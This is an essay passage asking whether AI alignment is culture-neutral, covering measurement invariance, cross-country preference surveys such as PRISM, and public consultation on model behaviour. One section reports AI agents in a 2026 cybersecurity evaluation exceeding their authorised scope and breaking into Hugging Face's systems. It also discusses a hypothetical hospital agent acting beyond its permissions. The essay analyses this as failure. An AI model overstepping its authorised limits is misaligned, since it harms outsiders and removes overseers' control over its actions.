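The choice is easier to dispute when it is written in a constitution, which can state the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness in a sentence. A reader of Anthropic's mixed dataset would struggle to work out how much helpfulness it gives up for harmlessness. Developers can also ask the public which principles to include, as Anthropic and its partners did in an experiment they published in 2024, but developers still have to decide whom to invite and how to count the votes.

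## Is alignment culture-neutral on either view?

Companies offer the same chatbots in many countries. If someone has to decide whose ratings count and how to combine them, people in one country may get a chatbot that reflects another country's values. But alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people want, also looks like an engineering problem, and such problems often have the same solution everywhere.

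A problem, method or target is culture-neutral if its correct treatment doesn't depend on the values of a particular culture. Someone who calls alignment culture-neutral could mean any of these claims:

- Neutral methods: the same techniques work whatever target people choose.
- A shared target: the same target is right for everyone.
- Shared failures: some outcomes are failures on any target that people could reasonably defend.

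A home thermostat's method is neutral because it works equally well at 17 and 23 degrees. The family may still argue about which temperature to set, although they would all call 60 degrees a failure.

### Who says that alignment is neutral?

A definition by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano supports the case for neutral methods. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano (2018) calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". H could live anywhere and want almost anything. Christiano uses "alignment" only for getting an AI to try to do the right thing, not for working out which thing is right. An assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned if it thought she wanted apples.

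This definition excludes many cultural disputes from alignment, but not all. Christiano admits that "what H wants" is an even more troublesome phrase than "trying", and that clarifying it is part of the alignment problem. The phrase is troublesome partly because inferring what people want requires assumptions about their mistakes, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, and cultures differ in what they consider a mistake.

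Christiano also gave an example of a shared failure on the podcast AXRP (2021), where he described a typical bad case as an AI working at cross purposes to humanity, perhaps because it wants a lot of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. Here H is humanity rather than a single operator. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, point out that most technical discussions involve one person and one AI agent, and that researchers also need to consider alignment with whole societies. Almost any description of what humanity wants will rule out the paperclips. For ordinary questions, though, "what humanity wants" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a rule for combining what different people want.

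The idea of a shared target is less often stated outright. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues think much of the field relies on it without saying so. They call this assumption the Axiom of Rational Convergence, which holds that rational people would eventually agree on one set of values if they had enough time and information and were free from bias and coercion. Their main example is a 2004 proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that AI should pursue what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster". This would give everyone the same target only if their improved wishes agreed. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that careful versions of the proposal allow for great uncertainty about what those wishes would be.

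None of these authors claims that alignment is culture-neutral in all three senses. Full neutrality is mostly a view that critics attribute to others, so testing each claim separately is more useful.

### Can developers load any values later?

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) calls the strongest form of the view that methods are neutral the "simple thesis". On this thesis, researchers can solve the technical problem first and load whatever values they like afterwards. Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, doubts it. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to collect as much reward as possible, which resembles utilitarianism, the theory that people should produce as much happiness as they can. Moral theories that include rights, which forbid some actions however much good they would do, may be harder to build in.

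Suppose a chatbot earns up to 8 points for a useful answer and loses 20 points for revealing someone's home address. If it knew exactly what each answer would reveal, it would never give the address away, because 8 points can't make up for 20. The penalty would work just like a right to privacy. But if an answer has a 10% chance of revealing the address, the expected penalty is only 2 points, so the chatbot would give any such answer worth more than 2. Someone who believes in a right to privacy may not accept that trade.

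Developers could raise the penalty or put a separate limit on the risk. Gabriel considers such limits promising, but notes that developers must specify them fully in advance and that systems tend to respect them only approximately. He concludes only that the methods may influence which values developers can build in.

Part of Gabriel's worry has weakened since 2020. He thought that theories based on giving reasons would be especially hard to build into AI systems, because few of them could handle the idea of a reason. Chatbots can now discuss reasons at length, and written principles can express a duty as easily as a goal. But developers who train a system on a single score still face the problem of trading a right against a reward.

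Even the claim that a method works can involve a choice. Jacobs argues that robustness, roughly how well a system performs across contexts, seems neutral but depends on decisions about how to assess it. A team that tests its chatbot only in English might call a training method robust even though the chatbot fails in Hindi. Testing in Hindi would reveal the failure, but someone has to decide which languages matter enough to test. Engineers can reasonably aim for neutral methods, which Gabriel recommends as a design principle, but they can't assume they have achieved neutrality.

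### What people mean by "helpful"

On the measurement view, whether a target is neutral is largely a factual question. Suppose a company wants its chatbot to be helpful. It can train the chatbot in the same way everywhere if people in different cultures have the same construct in mind when they say "helpful", and if its questions measure that construct in the same way. This second condition is measurement invariance. If Y is a rating, η the level of the construct and G the rater's group, it requires

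P(Y | η, G) = P(Y | η)

In words, people who find an answer equally helpful are equally likely to give it each possible rating, whichever group they belong to. A simple model shows how this can fail:

rating = a + b × helpfulness + chance error

A higher a means a country's raters are more generous, and a higher b means they spread their scores more widely. Developers can reduce both differences by asking each rater to compare answers, but comparisons don't help if "helpfulness" means different things in the two countries.

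Suppose that group 1 takes "helpful" to mean informative and group 2 takes it to mean supportive, as in Ghafouri and colleagues' example. Both groups use a scale from 0 to 10 to rate replies to someone who has just lost a job.

| Reply | How informative it is | How supportive it is | "Helpful" rating in group 1 | "Helpful" rating in group 2 | Average rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
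| A list of benefits and deadlines | 8 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 5.5 |
| A sympathetic message | 3 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 5.5 |

Averaged across both groups, the replies look equally helpful, which neither group believes. The groups agree completely about how informative and how supportive each reply is, and differ only in how they use the word "helpful."

The developer could stop using the word "helpful" and ask people which reply they would want to receive. If group 1 also wants the sympathetic message but wouldn't call it "helpful", the better question removes the disagreement. If group 1 wants the list, the groups have different preferences, which no translation will change. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend improving the questionnaire in the first case and say that personalising the chatbot may be appropriate in the second.

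Psychologists use a statistical test for differential item functioning. They compare people from different groups who gave similar answers to other questions about the same construct, and check whether they answer the suspect question differently. The test relies on the other questions working equally well in both groups. Researchers therefore need something like a reference standard here too, and a questionnaire written entirely in one culture may not contain one.

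### Evidence from several countries

The PRISM dataset, which Ghafouri and colleagues used to study inconsistent ratings, also allows comparisons between regions. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants chose their own topics and saw answers from up to four models at a time.

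Before the conversations, participants rated how important various qualities were in a chatbot, from 0 to 100. They largely agreed that it was important for a chatbot to be factual, fluent and helpful, with averages between 86 and 89. They were much more divided about whether it should reflect their values (average 54, standard deviation 26). Their agreement on helpfulness doesn't show that they meant the same thing by it.

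Rankings of the models also varied between regions. Compared with the overall ranking, one of Mistral's models rose seven places among participants in Africa, one of Meta's Llama models fell seven places in Asia, and Google's PaLM 2 fell four in the United States. The ranking counted which of two models the same person scored higher, so the shifts can't be explained by some people giving higher scores than others. Chance might explain some of them, since the team found that samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings. Differences in the topics participants asked about might also contribute, though the team balanced the types of conversation to reduce this effect.

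No model was the majority's choice, even within one country. Americans would pick their top-ranked model over three random others 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Letting 100 white Americans choose the model gave better results on average for the US population than letting a representative 100 choose, but worse results for people who weren't white.

Everyone in PRISM spoke English, and the sample was disproportionately White, Western and educated. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) avoided much of this problem by surveying 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Professional translators prepared the questions. Each participant chose the best of four answers to each of 20 everyday prompts.

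Most of the answers differed along one of two dimensions that political scientists use to compare values around the world. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy. For each prompt, two answers took opposite ends of a dimension, one was balanced, and one was a Llama model's default answer. The researchers scored the ends 0 and 1 and the balanced answer 0.5, then averaged the scores of each person's choices, leaving out the default answers.

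In all five countries, most people's averages were near the middle, but a substantial share fell into each of the four combinations of values. A chatbot designed for the average Indian or American would therefore suit many Indians or Americans badly. Some of this spread may be chance, because each person answered only about seven prompts on each dimension. If people picked at random among the three scored answers, about a quarter would still average above 0.65 or below 0.35.

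The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 language models. When the models answered in English, nearly all their scores were on the secular and self-expression side, and 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on both dimensions. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, but less strongly, and some gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

This lean can distort human feedback, since raters can't choose an answer they never see. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but if every reply is secular, the ratings can't show that difference. Sets of four ordinary answers from a model included a traditional one only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. When the researchers asked a model for four answers that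 "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%.

They then tested whether models could learn each set of values from the two kinds of answers. An AI judge stood in for raters who always preferred, for example, the more traditional answer. Models trained on ordinary answers beat the originals on the chosen values about half the time, roughly what chance would give, while models trained on the more varied answers did so about 70–90% of the time.

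The measurement view explains this result well. Leaving out religious replies is a fault in the questionnaire, and developers can fix it without deciding whether religious or secular replies are better. But someone still has to decide which differences the answers should cover. The researchers focused on two dimensions, which they say don't cover all the variation in human values.

They used the improved method to collect 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the five countries, about two-thirds of them in languages other than English. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, and participants explained 44% of their choices. Researchers could use these explanations to check measurement invariance, for example by testing whether Brazilians and Italians who choose the same answer do so for the same reasons.

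### How reliably can researchers measure a model's values?

Researchers often judge a model's cultural leanings by giving it questionnaires written for people. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this approach on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 180 questions that people in 15 countries had already answered. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's number instead of its wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, these trivial changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114.

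The answer options given to a model could also create an apparent bias. Earlier researchers had reported that GPT-4o valued the lives of people from some countries more than others. Khan and colleagues found a similar ranking when they forced the model to choose between countries, but when they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o selected it in every comparison between the 11 countries.

They also told the models to answer as people from a particular country would. With one published prompt, the models' answers were on average about six times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from one another. A prompt the team optimised on part of the data reduced this to about twice as far. To predict how Brazilians would answer, for example, it would have been better to use another country's answers than those of a model told to answer as a Brazilian.

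These results concern how researchers measure models, so they don't undermine the survey of 15,000 people or bear on whether people share a construct. They apply less directly to Zhang and colleagues' tests of models, which used ordinary written answers instead of multiple choice. The models are also from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may be steadier. But the findings weaken claims that a model "has" Western or Indian values when the only evidence is a questionnaire in one format. They also show that developers can't always give a model a culture's values just by naming the country in a prompt.

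### If the disagreement never ends

On the normative view, the choice of an alignment target can't be culture-neutral, even though the methods for reaching it can be. A developer in any country could use the same software to train a chatbot to please the majority or to protect whoever is worst off. Neither the software nor a better survey can determine which target is right.

A believer in the Axiom of Rational Convergence could reply that the disagreement is temporary. Leibo and colleagues compare the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They suggest that researchers can likewise drop the axiom and still have a workable approach to AI safety. The image in their title comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a large quilt rather than seeing a deep truth more clearly.

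They argue that some disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. Fairness can mean equal shares, shares according to need, rewards for effort or respect for rank, and societies have built different institutions on each idea. People also struggle to tell which of their own rules are local customs and which are essential to co-operation, because they learn both in the same way and face the same disapproval for breaking them.

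This evidence doesn't refute the axiom, which describes what would happen under ideal conditions that nobody has observed. But it makes the axiom less useful to a company that has to release a chatbot this year. Even if everyone would agree after a thousand years of careful discussion, the company doesn't know what they would agree on.

Leibo and colleagues go further than the normative view requires. They do not assume that people will come to agree on any kind of question, including factual ones, because standards of evidence also vary between cultures. But they accept that better information can resolve some disagreements. For example, the hospital software's manufacturer confirmed the researchers' finding of bias. Someone can therefore reject convergence on values and still accept that this kind of agreement is possible.

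They propose that communities should shape the AI systems they use and that many institutions should share control, rather than one set of values applying to everybody. The company that supplies the underlying model would keep basic safety rules, and other developers would adapt the model to different settings. They deny that this means "anything goes", noting that people widely condemn extreme acts such as war crimes. So even these critics of a single set of values want some rules to apply everywhere, although they defend those rules as practical arrangements rather than timeless truths.

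Gabriel explains how people could agree on such rules without agreeing about morality. He borrows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of an "overlapping consensus", in which people accept the same principle for different reasons. One person may support a right to life because they believe life is sacred, and another because the right makes everyone safer. Gabriel reports that scholars have found justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. Cultural differences therefore don't rule out shared minimum standards.

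It is less clear how much those standards can settle. Rights that only forbid harm have wide support but give little guidance on which of two harmless answers a chatbot should give. Rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. Gabriel also discusses a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines that found five common principles, including fairness and privacy. The guidelines differed on what the principles meant and how to apply them, and many came from companies and richer countries.

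Gabriel's starting point isn't completely neutral either. He assumes that people are free and equal, which someone who thinks fairness means respect for rank might reject. He could accept this limit, since he doesn't think every society's idea of justice should be allowed to govern AI. But his proposal then rests on a moral judgement that he expects most people to share, not on neutrality between all moral views.

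### Failures on every target

An outcome is a shared failure if, on every defensible target, the system could have done better. Giving the care programme's only place to patient D was a shared failure because D ranked last on every target.

A case from July 2026 seems to qualify. AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation went beyond their authorised scope and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI hadn't asked for this and Hugging Face hadn't agreed to it. People who want chatbots to give religious advice and people who want secular advice can both call it a failure, even if they disagree about everything on Zhang and colleagues' questionnaire, because the limit the agents crossed had nothing to do with those values.

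Exceeding authorised scope isn't a failure on every target, though. Suppose a hospital has authorised an AI agent only to reorder supplies. If the agent discovered that a drug was contaminated and warned the wards without permission, some people would say it should have stayed within its limits, because hospitals can't rely on software that decides for itself when to exceed them. Others would say it did the right thing. The Hugging Face case is clearer because the agents harmed an outsider and didn't help anyone in a way that could excuse the harm.

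The claim of shared failures holds only if the list of targets is limited to defensible ones. If the list included the target of someone who simply wanted to damage Hugging Face, the break-in would not be a failure on every target. Deciding which targets are defensible requires a small moral judgement, but people from very different cultures can agree on that judgement more easily than on a complete set of values.

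Leibo and colleagues object that even survival isn't a neutral goal, since many cultures put sacred values above it. This shows that people rank survival differently against other goods, but someone who would die for a faith wouldn't therefore accept dying for paperclips. Their stronger objection is that turning "prevent human extinction" into a concrete plan requires deciding which harms are acceptable and who should bear them. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when everyone agrees that a break-in was a failure but disagrees about whether the company should delay its next model by a month or a year to prevent another.

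The two views mostly agree about these cases. Engineers can measure how often agents leave their authorised scope, and compare ways of preventing it, without settling what a good answer about religion is. People still have to decide how much usefulness to give up for a lower risk.

### Asking the public

Companies can ask the public about the choices that remain. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave. It compared their views with its Model Spec, which sets out the models' intended behaviour, and then changed parts of the document.

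This is a useful but limited way to sample opinion. With 1,000 people chosen at random from one population, the standard error of a percentage is at most about 1.6 points. If the 1,000 came equally from 20 countries, each country would have 50 people and a standard error of up to about 7 points. With a sample that size, researchers could detect that most people dislike a rule but could easily miss a moderate difference between two countries. Volunteers who are comfortable with online surveys may also differ from other people in their countries.

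Measuring people's views accurately doesn't authorise anyone to decide for them. A poll of 1,000 voters can predict an election quite accurately, but it doesn't entitle the polling company to appoint the winner. In an election, voters have a recognised right to decide, and the result binds the candidates. In OpenAI's exercise, the company chose the participants and the questions, and decided which changes to make. The participants gave advice, and people who didn't take part hadn't authorised them to speak for a country or a culture.

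If the target is what most people want, the measurement view may require only a good sample. On the normative view, the company must also justify why it, or the people it consulted, may choose for everyone else. Kirk and colleagues write that effective participation requires "being asked and being heard". A company could come closer to authorisation by letting an independent body choose the participants and questions, and by committing in advance to follow the result or explain publicly why it won't. People in different countries would still have to accept that body's authority, because a survey can't give it that authority.
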